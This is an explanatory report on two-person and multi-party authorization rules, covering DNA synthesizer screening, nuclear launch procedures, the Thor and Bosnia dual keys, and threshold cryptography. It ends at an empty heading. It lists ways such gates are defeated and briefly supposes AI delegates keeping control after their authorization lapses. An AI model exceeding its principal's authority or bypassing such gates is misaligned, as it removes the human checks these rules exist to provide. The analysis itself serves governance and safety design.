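# Multi-party authorization and two-person rules for catastrophic capabilities without a sovereign

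## What is a two-person rule, and what does it need when no one is in charge?

A two-person rule allows a dangerous action only if at least two people agree to it. Armed forces apply such rules to nuclear weapons, and engineers now build them into laboratory equipment and computer systems. The general name is multi-party authorization, since the parties may be organizations or software as well as people, and there may be many more than two. The question here is whether such rules could control actions that might kill very many people, such as making a pandemic pathogen or running AI at very large scale, with no central authority to run them.

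A benchtop DNA synthesizer is a machine about the size of a small refrigerator that makes custom DNA in the user's own laboratory. That DNA could be part of a vaccine or part of a dangerous virus. *Securing Benchtop DNA Synthesizers* (2024), from the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, describes a version that needs outside permission for each order. The user sends the order to a central server, which screens it and returns a digital certificate for that one sequence. If the laboratory keeps its machine off the internet, someone brings the permission in on a hardware token. SecureDNA, a free screening system, already works this way in benchtop devices.

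Some scientists have good reasons to want hazardous DNA. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips et al., 2024) describes how SecureDNA handles their orders. When an order from a benchtop machine matches a known hazard, SecureDNA's refusal is final unless the scientist holds an exemption that covers that hazard. Only the institution's biosafety officer can sign the exemption, using their own security key, so the scientist cannot get the DNA alone.

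In that arrangement the biosafety officer is a *keyholder*, meaning a person, organization or AI system whose agreement counts towards authorizing an action. The lock on the machine and the screening service behind it form the *gate*, which is any device, service or procedure that blocks an action until enough keyholders have agreed. *Towards Hardware-Governed Benchtop DNA Synthesizers* (Srimokla and Petrie, 2026) proposes a stricter gate, which so far exists only as a design. A processor inside the synthesizer would send a regulator the screening result, the machine's identity and a fresh random number. The regulator would sign that exact request. The processor would let the machine run only after checking that the signature is valid and refers to the sequence about to be made.

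A gate has to control what people can physically do, which may differ from what they are permitted to do. Lewis and Tertrais (2019) make this distinction for nuclear weapons in *Pressing the Button*. A single leader may hold the legal authority to order a strike, while the two-person rule divides the ability to carry it out among several people, such as the members of a launch crew. Similarly, a signed form in a laboratory gives permission, but it doesn't prevent anyone from switching on an unlocked machine.

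### Three out of five

Most schemes with more than two keyholders require only some of them to agree. In a *threshold scheme*, written k-of-n, at least k of the n keyholders must agree.

SecureDNA contains one. To compare orders with its list of hazards while keeping both private, the system scrambles them with a secret key. If a single server held that key, an intruder who took over the server would have the key, and if the server went offline, DNA synthesis everywhere would stop. Baum and colleagues therefore divide the key among several servers by secret sharing, a way of splitting a secret so that any k shares are enough to use it and fewer reveal nothing. Their worked example has five servers and a threshold of three. (These servers never see the order, so their cooperation is no opinion on whether it is safe. They are keyholders in a thin sense, but the arithmetic is the same.)

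Suppose five people, A, B, C, D and E, hold keys, and any three of them can authorize an action, so ten different trios could do it. If A and B refuse, the other three can still go ahead. If C also refuses, only D and E are left, which is too few. It therefore takes three refusals to be certain of stopping the action.

In general, if m keyholders refuse, n − m remain, and the action fails when n − m is less than k. The smallest such m is n − k + 1. This is the size of the *blocking group*, the smallest group of keyholders that can stop an action by refusing.

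| Rule | Keyholders needed to authorize | Keyholders needed to block |
|---|---|---|
| 2-of-2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2-of-5 | 2 | 4 |
| 3-of-5 | 3 | 3 |
| 4-of-5 | 4 | 2 |
| 5-of-5 | 5 | 1 |
| 51-of-100 | 51 | 50 |

In any threshold scheme with n keyholders, the number needed to approve an action and the smallest number that can block it always add up to n + 1. Raising the threshold by one therefore lowers the number needed to block by one, which makes the action harder to misuse but easier to obstruct. Obstruction can also be accidental. A 5-of-5 rule fails if one keyholder dies or loses a key, while SecureDNA's 3-of-5 arrangement keeps working with two servers offline.

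Designers can treat a refusal differently from silence. *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (2026), which concerns approval of actions by AI agents, sets separate thresholds for approvals and rejections, and gives some evaluators a veto. Suppose there are five evaluators, none with a veto, and an action needs three approvals but fails if two evaluators reject it. With three approvals and two rejections, the action fails, although it would pass under a plain 3-of-5 rule. Two evaluators can therefore block an action by rejecting it, but blocking it by not voting still takes three. An evaluator with a veto can block it alone. If the votes produce neither an approval nor a rejection, the scheme escalates the decision.

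### Error and malice

People use two-person rules for two different purposes, and the same rule may serve one well and the other badly.

The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013), an instruction since replaced, covers both mistakes and deliberate violations: a lone individual must not be able to perform "an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure". An incorrect act may be an honest mistake. Someone who makes one usually wants a colleague to catch it, so a second person who reads the checklist aloud helps a good deal, even if nothing physically prevents the first from carrying on. An unauthorized procedure may be deliberate, in which case the first person is trying to get past the second and will choose a moment when nobody is looking.

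Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, valued computer safeguards that prevent mistakes, but held that such a safeguard gives little protection if a user can deliberately bypass it. For example, an "are you sure?" dialog box might save a tired technician from a bad error, but it would not slow down someone intent on murder.

The second person also needs different qualities in the two cases. To catch an error, a keyholder has to understand the task. The standard US definition, in the National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary entry *two-person control*, requires each person to be capable of detecting incorrect or unauthorized procedures. The keyholders also need to be prone to different mistakes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that checks which share a model, a data source or a mistaken assumption may fail together.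 For example, two officers trained from the same faulty manual will probably approve the same mistake. The paper adds that reviewers need enough information and a practical ability to refuse.

Whether a two-person rule protects against malice depends on who controls the keyholders. In *Who Can Make the Action Happen?*, Wu, Wang and Zhang (2026) count "trust domains" instead of components, with a trust domain meaning everything under the same control. If one administrator can issue both approvals or switch off the second check, the two approvals count as one. By this count, a 3-of-5 rule whose keyholders all answer to one employer is a 1-of-1 rule for that employer, though it may still catch many accidental errors.

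### What an army does for its two-person rule

An ordinary two-person rule might require two people with two keys to open one lock. It works because someone else, usually a state or an army acting for one, does a great deal in the background. Here, a *sovereign* is an authority that can impose rules on everyone in its reach and punish those who break them. The sovereign does four jobs for the rule, all of which appear in the eight-page 2013 Air Force instruction.

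The authority in charge chooses the keyholders. A two-person team must consist of people whom the Air Force has certified as reliable, trained, and assigned to the task, and two people with only interim certification may not pair up. The US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015) sets out the large system behind this certification. Candidates must agree to let officials review their medical, police, employment and credit records. Once certified, they must report anything about themselves or their colleagues that might affect reliability, and officials keep monitoring them and can suspend or remove them. A lighter civilian version, the US government control reproduced in G5 Cybersecurity's *NIST SP 800-53*, suggests rotating the people who give dual approvals to make collusion less likely.

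The authority in charge also builds and guards the gate that enforces the rule. The US Department of Energy's *Two-Person Concept (TPC)* aims to keep any lone individual from having unrestricted access to nuclear explosives. Air Force units pursue that aim by marking out "no-lone zones", where at least two authorized people must be present during any task, and controlling who enters them. A person guarding the entrance cannot count as the second member of a team inside. Seals on sensitive parts show whether anyone has tampered with them, and the people who store the seals are not allowed to install them. *Two-man rule* (Wellerstein, 2018) mentions the best-known physical gate, a pair of launch keys set too far apart for one person to turn both.

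The US Air Force backs its two-person rule with criminal punishment. Under its instruction, service members who break the rule violate Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal law of the US armed forces. The instruction also requires units to report a violation whenever a lone person in a no-lone zone had the opportunity to tamper with a weapon, whether or not that person touched anything. *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020), which replaced that instruction, kept the criminal penalty.

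The last job, which is easy to overlook, is changing the rule. Someone has to be able to grant exceptions and write new versions, because drafters can't foresee every circumstance. The 2013 instruction permits deviations in a real emergency, which does not include war exercises. The 2020 instruction marks unit-level requirements with a tier that identifies who may waive them. Some changes come slowly. *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards*, from the Department of Defense, announces an update to standards whose substance had stayed the same since 1960.

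Whoever can change the rule has a share of power over the action. Wu and colleagues give an example from a security protocol by their own company, Havenlon. The ordinary route to a protected action needs contributions from five separate trust domains, but a route that involves replacing a certificate needs only three. Anyone who read only the ordinary procedure would overestimate how many parties had to agree.

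### Everyone has a delegate and no one rules

The DNA synthesizer also depends on sovereigns. A foundation in Switzerland issues SecureDNA's exemption certificates to national biosafety authorities, which then certify local officers. Srimokla and Petrie's machine requires a regulator's signature. Because someone might steal or misuse the regulator's signing key, they propose requiring signatures from several regulators, which spreads the risk but still assumes that regulators exist.

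Between states, this assumption is already shaky. Each government is sovereign at home and none is sovereign over the others. The harder case is a possible future in which no one rules at all and every person has a powerful AI *delegate*, an AI system that acts for one *principal*, the person or organization on whose behalf it works. (Saltzer and Schroeder used "principal" for any entity to which a computer system grants authorizations. The narrower meaning applies here.)

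A person who wants to do something catastrophic today usually needs help from colleagues, technicians or suppliers, any of whom might refuse or call the police. This works as a rough multi-party rule that nobody had to design. If a delegate can do the helpers' work, the principal no longer has to ask them, and this informal rule disappears. But delegates could also make a formal rule much easier to run. They could review strangers' requests in the middle of the night, which few people would agree to do, so a scheme might have thousands of keyholders instead of five.

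A delegate's agreement should count only as far as its principal has allowed. For example, a person who authorizes a delegate to handle household bills has not authorized it to vote on virus research. *The Axiom of Consent* (2026) holds that an earlier authorization to act for someone matters only within its scope and duration. If the principal cannot reasonably withdraw it, the delegate may keep control after the authorization has lapsed.

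Even with millions of willing delegates, someone would still have to do the four jobs. If existing keyholders choose new ones, a faction might admit only its friends. The builders of the gate might keep a private way through. If any k keyholders can amend a k-of-n rule, they can vote to lower k. Punishment is the most awkward job, because a body strong enough to punish everyone who bypasses the gate is a sovereign, or close to becoming one. The open question is whether the jobs can be divided among the parties, built into machinery or done without.

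Anyone trying to defeat a multi-party rule has four basic ways to do it:

- **Collusion:** enough keyholders to meet the threshold willingly agree to an action that the rule exists to prevent.
- **Coercion:** someone uses threats or force to make keyholders agree.
- **Forgery:** someone gets the gate to count agreement that the keyholders never gave, or that they gave to something else.
- **Evasion:** someone carries out the action by a route that does not pass through the gate.

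## How have armed forces used two-key rules?

On American missile bases, everyone who holds a launch key answers to the same government, and a two-person rule keeps a few officers from starting a war by themselves. In Britain around 1960 and in Bosnia in the 1990s, the keys belonged to separate powers, and neither could order the other to turn one. These arrangements come closer to a world without a sovereign, but they left open the risk that a keyholder would refuse when they ought to agree, which the American designers had worked hard to remove.

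### Launching a Minuteman missile

The United States keeps about 400 Minuteman III nuclear missiles in silos in Wyoming, Montana and North Dakota. Crews of two officers control them from underground launch centers. *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (Blair, 2018) describes a launch order shorter than a tweet. The order specifies the war plan and start time and includes two codes. One code unlocks the missiles, and the other must match a code in the crew's safe.

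The National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* describes the Cold War launch procedure at Delta One, a launch center that is now part of a historic site. After an alarm sounded and a coded message arrived, the two officers verified the message, took two launch keys from a safe, and each put one into their own console. The commander then read the codes aloud letter by letter, and the deputy verified and repeated each letter. Finally, they turned their keys in unison. The switches were 12 feet apart, so one person could not reach both.

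Today's two-person launch crews need all four hands to turn a key and three other switches simultaneously, according to Wiese's Air Force article *The myth of the big red button*. Stars and Stripes (2025) likewise describes two operators each using both hands to work switches during a demonstration in a replica launch center.

All this produces a single vote. A second vote must come from another launch center or an airborne command post before any missile can launch. The extra step adds little time. Blair estimates that a crew can finish its checklist in just over a minute, and that all 400 missiles could be launched within five minutes of the president's order.

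The keys are also useless without the unlocking code. An officer quoted by Wiese compares unlocking to cocking a pistol before pulling the trigger. Many US nuclear weapons have a similar safeguard called a *permissive action link*, a coded lock that prevents anyone from arming the weapon without the right code. Dumbacher's *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* dates these links to the 1960s.

Two officers who conspire can defeat a rule that requires two officers, and four can defeat a rule that requires two crews. A coded lock prevents this if the code is held elsewhere, because the crews can't fire without it, however many of them conspire. Blair writes that only the Pentagon war room and its alternate command centers hold the codes that go into a Minuteman launch order, which in effect makes them another keyholder whose agreement is required. The drawback is that the missiles would be useless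 if every code holder were dead or out of contact, which is presumably one reason why there are several command centers.

### A system built to overcome refusal

Nuclear planners want weapons that always work when the proper authority gives the order and never work otherwise. An article in War on the Rocks calls this the always/never dilemma and presents the two-person rule as a common way to manage it. According to Wiese, the Air Force uses "nuclear surety" for the "never" half, preventing launches that the president has not ordered, and "positive control" for the "always" half, being able to launch despite any obstacle when the president orders it.

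The voting system prevents a single crew from launching alone. It also lets other launch centers override a center that tries to block an authorized order, so one crew cannot stop a launch.

If five launch centers can vote on the same missiles and any two votes are enough, then by the formula for blocking groups, stopping a launch would require four centers to refuse. Each vote needs both members of a crew, so one unwilling officer in each of those four centers would be enough, but all four would have to refuse within minutes. Even then, the launch might go ahead. Wiese reports that the missiles can be set to accept commands from an aircraft, which could launch them even if every crew on the ground were compromised.

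The screening of personnel follows the same logic. The Personnel Reliability Program is supposed to weed out people unlikely to turn the key when the order comes, as well as people likely to launch without one. (Certified officers can still misbehave: in 2014 the Air Force discovered widespread cheating on proficiency tests at a missile base in Montana.)

The Air Force has largely solved the problem of wrongful refusal, but only by defining it narrowly, as refusal of an authentic order. The crew can use its codes to verify that an order came through the right channel, but not that it is sane, so an authentic order may still be one that nobody should obey.

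### One person at the top

Only the US president can give the order, and the president needs nobody's consent. Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University, told PBS that there is "not a two-man rule at the very top". Lewis and Tertrais pointed to this gap between authority and ability.

Blair describes how the president would decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. A military aide who stays near the president carries the "football", a satchel of war plans. The president confers, by secure line if necessary, with whichever senior advisers can be reached. The head of Strategic Command, the military command in charge of nuclear forces, explains the options. The president may ask the advisers for their views or ignore them. When the president chooses, staff in the Pentagon war room ask for a code to confirm the president's identity, then send the launch order straight to the crews.

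Blair writes that the secretary of defense's only role is to give advice if asked, although many people believe that the secretary has to confirm the order.

President Truman adopted this concentration of power at the end of the Second World War, Dumbacher explains, to limit what his generals could do with the new weapon. But according to Blair, presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan gave military commanders extensive advance permission to use nuclear weapons, and the government withdrew it only at the end of the Cold War. The historian Alex Wellerstein writes in Smithsonian Magazine that leaders under Eisenhower delegated this authority because they feared a Soviet surprise attack more than a rogue general. He adds that the whole system rests on directives and regulations instead of laws, so policy can change quite dramatically.

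The authority to use nuclear weapons did not have to rest with the President alone. The President and the Bomb's *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman* contrasts the American arrangement with the Soviet Union's, where a committee, the Politburo, could delegate that authority to the military.

#### Adding a second decision-maker

Reformers want to add other people to the decision, either from Congress or from the executive branch.

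The best-known congressional proposal, a bill by Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu, would forbid the president from using nuclear weapons first unless Congress had declared war and specifically authorized their use. The president could still retaliate alone against a confirmed nuclear attack. Blair argues that Congress might take too long if an enemy strike seemed imminent, and that once it had given permission, the president could still make a terrible decision alone as the crisis changed.

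Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman would instead require two officials to act before any first use. The secretary of defense would confirm that the order came from the president, and the attorney general would certify that it was legal. Blair considers this one of the strongest proposals, partly because it would guard against hackers faking a presidential order. But he warns that the attorney general could end up approving orders automatically unless lawyers settle the hard questions in advance, and that Congress may lack the constitutional power to impose such a rule. *Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, a law journal article, goes further and would require the president, vice president and secretary of defense all to concur. It rejects consultation alone as too weak.

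Both versions have an independence problem because the president appoints the secretary of defense and the attorney general and can dismiss them. A second keyholder whom the president can replace may still catch an error or a forgery, but is a doubtful check on a determined president. A better candidate is the vice president, whom the president cannot fire.

Improvised second keys have a poor record too. Blair recounts that during the Watergate scandal, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger and Secretary of State Henry Kissinger reportedly told the Pentagon to check with them before carrying out any strange orders from President Nixon. That may have been prudent, but it had dubious legal standing and depended on who was in office. More recently, a former and a serving head of Strategic Command said reassuringly that officers would disobey an illegal order. Blair was unconvinced, because the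 war room sends the order directly to the firing crews, so senior commanders would learn of it too late to stop it, and because military lawyers have already approved the plans from which a president would choose.

None of these proposals has much support in Congress. Dumbacher cites a poll in which 61 percent of Americans were uncomfortable with the president's sole authority, but notes that few legislators have backed the bills. The war in Iran has since revived the argument. In May 2026, *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape' in Iran* (Slovic and McDermott, 2026) called on legislators and officials to act as a check. By November, more than 200 organizations were urging Congress to prevent a nuclear attack (Kyrylenko, 2026, *Coalition Urges Congress to Stop Trump From Nuking Iran*).

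#### The objection from speed

The standard objection to requiring a second decision-maker is that there is no time to involve one. A missile from the other side of the world takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a nearby submarine takes about 15. Detecting the attack, assessing it and sending the order use up most of that time. The Congressional Research Service cites estimates that the president would have less than ten minutes to absorb the information and decide. Blair puts it at six minutes or less in some situations, after a briefing as short as 30 seconds.

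A second keyholder would have to be awake, reachable and briefed within the same few minutes. In exercises and real missile alerts over the decade before Blair wrote, notification often failed to reach key advisers in time, and sometimes none of them joined the call. If a rule requires everyone's agreement, an official who can't be reached blocks action just as a refusal would.

This is a serious objection to sharing control over retaliation, but a much weaker one to sharing control over a first strike, where the president usually chooses the moment and planning may last days or weeks. Both the Markey-Lieu bill and the Betts-Waxman proposal apply only to first use. The difficult case is in between, when a president believes an enemy is about to launch and wants to strike before it does.

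The hurry is also partly a choice. Silo-based missiles are vulnerable, which creates pressure to fire them before incoming warheads arrive. Submarines at sea can wait for months, so Blair would get rid of the silos. Dumbacher notes that current policy already allows a president to absorb a first attack and respond later, though the losses would be catastrophic.

Wrongly blocking a first strike also does less harm than wrongly blocking retaliation. After a blocked first strike, the president still has every other option, including asking again the next day. But if an enemy comes to expect that an official will block retaliation, the threat of retaliation may no longer deter that enemy.

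### Thor: two governments, one missile

From 1959 to 1963, launching a Thor missile from Britain required both a British and an American officer. Each missile had a range of 1,500 miles and a warhead about a hundred times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. In *The Other Other Missiles of October*, Twigge and Scott (2000) used archives and letters from former launch officers to reconstruct how the two governments shared control of the 60 missiles.

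Britain's Royal Air Force (RAF) operated the missiles, while American officers had custody of the warheads. The February 1958 agreement made any launch "a matter for joint decision by the two governments". Politics strongly influenced this arrangement. The Labour opposition was attacking the British government for its lack of control over American nuclear operations in Britain, and the government asked for a clause that "would at least appear to give the UK some physical control".

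Orders travelled down two separate chains of command, one from the US Strategic Air Command and one from the British Air Ministry, which met only at the missile squadron. The British key started the launch sequence and the American key armed the warhead. The British key alone would have launched the missile with its warhead unarmed, so launching an armed warhead required both keys.

The planners at first wanted to add a second barrier by storing the warheads away from the missiles and fitting them only in a crisis. Getting a missile ready to launch would then have taken 24 hours if the warheads were at the main missile bases, or 57 hours if they were at the airbase at Lakenheath, compared with 15 minutes if the warhead was already attached. British intelligence expected only 24 hours' warning of a heavy Soviet attack. The warheads were fitted to the missiles in May 1960.

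That left the American key as the only real sign of American custody. A memorandum to the US secretary of state pointed out that if holding one firing key amounted to exclusive custody, Britain could claim exclusive custody too. Speed was the reason for removing a safeguard, and it was later an argument against adding a second person to the president's decision.

The remaining safeguard had faults. In 1960 an RAF launch officer accidentally armed a Thor by leaning on the American keyway. American technicians and the manufacturer began fixing all the missiles. One former officer recalled that devising ways around the dual key was "a game we all played", apparently to find weaknesses rather than exploit them. The political scientist Scott Sagan has argued more broadly that added safeguards can create new dangers.

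The two vetoes were equal on paper, but the British one was stronger in practice. Thor never had permissive action links, and Twigge and Scott think it "perhaps not impossible" that British crews could have armed the missiles alone in a crisis. It was almost inconceivable that the Americans could have done the same, because only one American took part in the launch, surrounded by British personnel.

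The dual key covered only the last step. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the head of Britain's Bomber Command, Air Marshal Sir Kenneth Cross, put 59 of the 60 Thors at 15 minutes' readiness, apparently without consulting the American authorities. The American officers at the bases could see and report these preparations, but the agreement gave them no veto.

No authority stood above the two governments to enforce the agreement. They kept to it because they were allies against the same enemy and each had something the other needed. Britain had territory within range of the Soviet Union, and the United States had the warheads. Each also had its own people beside the missile, so it didn't have to rely on reports. Britain decided to end the deployment when it no longer thought Thor worth the money. It told the Americans in August 1962, and the last missiles left their stations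 a year later.

Either government could have wrongly refused to launch, and the other would have had no remedy. Both could tolerate this because neither relied on Thor. Britain had its own bomber force, and the United States had an estimated 5,000 other warheads that could reach the Soviet Union. Those other warheads also limited the value of the British key, which gave Britain a veto over 60 missiles but no say over the rest of the American arsenal. During the Cuban missile crisis, British military chiefs heard that Washington would notify them before any definitive action, but might only inform them, not consult them.

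### Bosnia: consent from the UN and NATO

In Bosnia, a refusal could lead directly to deaths. In June 1993, during the war that followed the breakup of Yugoslavia, the UN Security Council authorized peacekeepers and foreign aircraft to use force in support of six "safe areas", most of them Bosniac (Bosnian Muslim) enclaves under attack by Bosnian Serb forces. The peacekeepers were under UN command, and the aircraft belonged to NATO countries. The UN Secretary-General's *Srebrenica Report* (1999) describes how the two organizations shared control, and how the Secretary-General changed the arrangement after one of the safe areas fell.

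On August 9, 1993, NATO's governing council approved what became known as the dual key. Air strikes would need the agreement of both the UN's force commander and NATO's commander for southern Europe, and each needed authority from his own organization. The UN Secretary-General would authorize the first use of air power himself. The UN wanted a key because its lightly armed troops would be the obvious targets for revenge if NATO bombed.

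The UN side came to have two keys. A British minister told Parliament that commanders from either organization could ask for an air strike, but commanders from both had to agree to it, and Yasushi Akashi, the Secretary-General's special representative, then had to authorize it (Hansard, 1994).

The arrangement had some success. Serb forces pulled back from high ground near Sarajevo in August 1993 and moved many of their heavy weapons away from the city in February 1994. UN commanders partly credited the threat of air strikes. The arrangement worked less well when the keyholders had to act quickly.

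#### Delays, refusals and hostages

Peacekeepers first asked for NATO's help on March 12, 1994, when a Serb tank was shelling Bihac and rounds were landing near French troops. They wanted close air support, meaning attacks to protect soldiers under immediate fire rather than strikes on more distant targets. No support came, and the United Nations blames delays in the approval process, which was being used for the first time.

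In April 1994 Serb forces advanced on Gorazde, another safe area. This time the UN and NATO both agreed to act. NATO aircraft attacked on April 10 and 11, and the Serb bombardment stopped after each attack. On April 14 the Serbs took about 150 UN personnel hostage. Two days later they shot down a NATO aircraft during another air attack. NATO's southern commander then refused to approve any more strikes on individual tanks and similar targets because of the danger to his pilots.

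The hostage-taking worked, and Serb forces used it again after NATO air strikes in May 1995. *Responsibility of Command* (Bucknam, 2003), a study of how military commanders influenced the air campaign, concludes that threats against peacekeepers had restrained NATO's air power. The Serbs coerced keyholders into refusing an action, whereas people usually worry that keyholders will be coerced into agreeing to one. Coercing a refusal was easier because every party had to consent, so the Serbs needed to frighten only one of them, and the UN had thousands of soldiers within their reach.

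In June 1995 NATO's commander, Admiral Leighton Smith, asked to strike a Serb airbase after two planes broke the UN's ban on flights. The Spokesman-Review reported that the UN's commander, General Bernard Janvier, refused. Janvier "saw no reason to do it", Akashi said. The Los Angeles Times (1995) reported that Akashi had angered American officials by vetoing several requests for air support from General Rupert Smith, the UN commander in Bosnia.

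#### Srebrenica

Serb forces attacked the safe area of Srebrenica on July 6, 1995. The Dutch peacekeepers there asked for close air support more than once but received none until July 11, the day the town fell. The attackers threatened Dutch soldiers they had captured, and Akashi soon suspended the air strikes, a decision he defended (Reuters, 1995). In the following days Serb forces murdered thousands of men and boys. Global Issues' *UN establishes International Day of reflection for Srebrenica genocide* (2024) puts the death toll at 8,372 or more.

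Participants in a conference about Srebrenica, including former decision-makers, agreed that the "cumbersome" dual-key system had hampered an effective response, according to a report by the US Holocaust Memorial Museum (2015). Joris Voorhoeve, the Dutch defense minister at the time of the attacks, thought air power could have deterred them if anyone had threatened it systematically.

But the dual key was only one of several failures. The UN's commander had estimated that he needed about 34,000 more troops to deter attacks on the safe areas. The Security Council approved 7,600 and relied on the threat of air power to make up the difference. Seven months later, fewer than 3,000 of those troops had arrived. Bucknam adds that the governments with peacekeepers in Bosnia strongly opposed bombing. Some of them were also NATO members, so NATO might not have approved bombing even if it had held the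 only key. At most, the dual key can be blamed for giving each reluctant party a way to stop everyone else and for making it hard to tell who was responsible.

#### Moving the key

Ministers from the main countries involved met in London on July 21, 1995, and their chairman warned that an attack on Gorazde would meet a "substantial and decisive response". On July 25 and August 1, NATO's council authorized air strikes to defend the remaining safe areas if NATO and UN military commanders jointly judged the strikes necessary. Akashi worried that the new terms made air strikes practically automatic. The Secretary-General, Boutros Boutros-Ghali, overruled him and passed the UN's key to the force commander, with immediate effect.

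This was a smaller change than Washington wanted. The Los Angeles Times had described an American plan to bypass both Akashi and Janvier and give the key to Rupert Smith, who had been asking for air support. The UN instead gave the key to Janvier, the force commander who had refused the airbase strike in June.

The UN also kept its veto, since both organizations still had to agree. But it took a civilian official out of the chain and began working out with NATO in advance what would trigger a strike, which left less to argue about during an attack. At the end of August NATO began a bombing campaign, Operation Deliberate Force, which Bucknam says was important in bringing about a negotiated peace. The new procedure can't be given sole credit, because governments had also become more willing to use force after Srebrenica, and Rupert Smith later said that soldiers and politicians had not managed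 to work together until that August.

Unlike the Thor missiles, NATO's aircraft had no physical lock, so NATO could have bombed at any time without UN approval. Its pilots waited only because its members chose to respect the arrangement. The Security Council had authorized air power subject to close coordination with the Secretary-General, and several NATO governments had their own soldiers among the potential hostages. Boutros-Ghali could take the key away from Akashi, who worked for him, but nobody had the authority to take it away from the UN. If the UN had kept refusing, NATO could only have accepted the refusal or ignored it.

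## How can cryptography stop one person from acting alone?

In Bosnia, nothing physical stopped NATO from bombing without the UN's agreement. For a machine that takes digital orders, cryptography can provide something much closer to a lock, usually by requiring a digital signature. Digital signatures depend on two linked numbers, called the private key and the public key. The owner keeps the private key secret and uses it to sign messages. Anyone may have the public key, which can be used to check a signature but not to make one. If the machine accepts only orders signed with one particular private key, whoever has that key controls the machine.

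In *How to Share a Secret*, Shamir (1979) showed how to divide a secret number, such as a cryptographic key, among several people. SecureDNA's key servers are based on this method, called secret sharing. Spare copies would also guard against losing the key, but each copy would give a thief another target.

### Splitting a secret

Shamir began with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. With ordinary padlocks, they would need 462 locks, and each scientist would have to carry 252 keys. Every group of five must be unable to open at least one lock, and eleven people can form 462 such groups.

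In Shamir's method, a secret number can be the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each keyholder can receive a different point on the line. Two points determine a line, so any two keyholders can draw it and read off the secret. A single point lies on countless lines, so one keyholder acting alone can't work out the secret.

Suppose the secret is 11 and any two of three keyholders, A, B and C, should be able to recover it. The arithmetic is modulo 17, which means that numbers wrap around after 16, like hours on a clock: 17 becomes 0, 18 becomes 1 and so on. (Real systems use a prime number with dozens of digits.) A random slope between 0 and 16, here 4, gives the line f(x) = 11 + 4x. The shares are its values at 1, 2 and 3:

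- A receives f(1) = 15.
- B receives f(2) = 19, which wraps around to 2.
- C receives f(3) = 23, which wraps around to 6.

To recover the secret, A and B need f(0). On a straight line, the step from f(1) to f(0) is the same size as the step from f(2) to f(1), so f(0) = 2 × f(1) − f(2). That gives 2 × 15 − 2 = 28, which wraps around to 11.

A alone knows only that the line has the value 15 at x = 1. If the secret were 0, the slope would be 15; if it were 11, the slope would be 4; and if it were 16, the slope would be 16. Every possible secret fits exactly one slope, and all the slopes were equally likely, so A has learned nothing about the secret, and a faster computer would not help. With ordinary positive numbers that don't wrap around, A could conclude that the secret was no more than 15.

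A higher threshold uses a curve instead of a line. Three points determine a parabola, so a parabola gives a 3-of-n scheme. In general, a k-of-n scheme uses a polynomial of degree k − 1. A scheme can also give some keyholders more shares than others. In one of Shamir's examples, any three executives can sign a company's checks, but the president has three shares and can sign alone.

*Nuclear Command and Control*, a textbook chapter, describes a military use of secret sharing. In the late 1970s, American planners worried that a Soviet strike on the country's leaders would leave its weapons intact but useless. As a backup, secret sharing could let surviving officials jointly arm a weapon. The chapter gives a hypothetical British rule that accepts two cabinet ministers, three generals, or one minister and two generals. Each minister gets a point on a line through the secret, and each general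 gets a point on a plane that contains the line. Two ministers can find the line, and the other combinations have the three points needed to find the plane.

### Signing without rebuilding the key

In Shamir's example, a company's executives carry their shares of the signing key on magnetic cards. A machine reads the cards, rebuilds the key, signs the check and destroys the key. But the machine briefly holds the whole key, so anyone who has secretly altered it to keep a copy can then sign checks without the executives.

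In a *multisignature* scheme, each keyholder signs the order with their own private key, and the gate counts the valid signatures. No master key exists for anyone to steal. The drawback is that every gate must store a list of the keyholders, and someone must update all the gates when a keyholder leaves.

With a *threshold signature*, the keyholders use their shares to produce one ordinary signature without bringing the shares together. *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024, RFC 9591) specifies a way to do this. Some FROST signatures pass the same check as Ed25519 signatures, a common type, so a manufacturer would not have to alter a machine that already accepts Ed25519 signatures.

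The trick is that each signer can do part of the calculation. A Schnorr signature, the type that FROST produces, contains a number z = r + c × s. Here s is the private key, r is a random number for one-time use, and c is a number computed partly from the message. Suppose A and B want to sign a message for which c is 3. Rebuilding the key would mean calculating 2 × 15 − 2. Instead, A handles the 2 × 15 and B handles the −2:

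- A picks the random number 5 and calculates 5 + 3 × (2 × 15) = 95, which wraps around to 10.
- B picks the random number 9 and calculates 9 + 3 × (−2) = 3.

The two results add up to 13. Someone with the whole key, 11, and the combined random number, 14, would have calculated 14 + 3 × 11 = 47, which also wraps around to 13. A and B produced the same signature without showing each other their shares or putting the whole key together.

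The random numbers keep the shares hidden, since B can't calculate A's share from A's result without knowing the 5. If A used the 5 again for another message, anyone who saw both results could subtract one from the other and work out A's share. Connolly and colleagues therefore forbid signers to reuse a random number.

FROST runs in two rounds. In the first, the signers publish commitments to their random numbers, which fix the numbers without revealing them. In the second, a coordinator sends out the message and all the commitments, each signer returns a partial signature, and the coordinator adds these up. Each signer uses two random numbers instead of one and ties them to the message and the other signers' commitments, which prevents a forgery attack that worked on earlier schemes. The coordinator learns no secrets, so a corrupt coordinator can block a signature but can't forge one.

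One signer can also spoil an attempt by going silent or sending invalid data. If enough other signers remain, they can try again without that person. A more basic weakness is that FROST relies on a mathematical problem that a large enough quantum computer could solve. Someone with such a computer could calculate the private key from the public key and sign without any keyholder's agreement.

For a handful of keyholders, a multisignature is probably better. It is simpler and records who agreed, whereas a threshold signature looks the same whichever keyholders produced it. Threshold signatures make more sense when there are many gates and they are hard to update.

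### The dealer's copy

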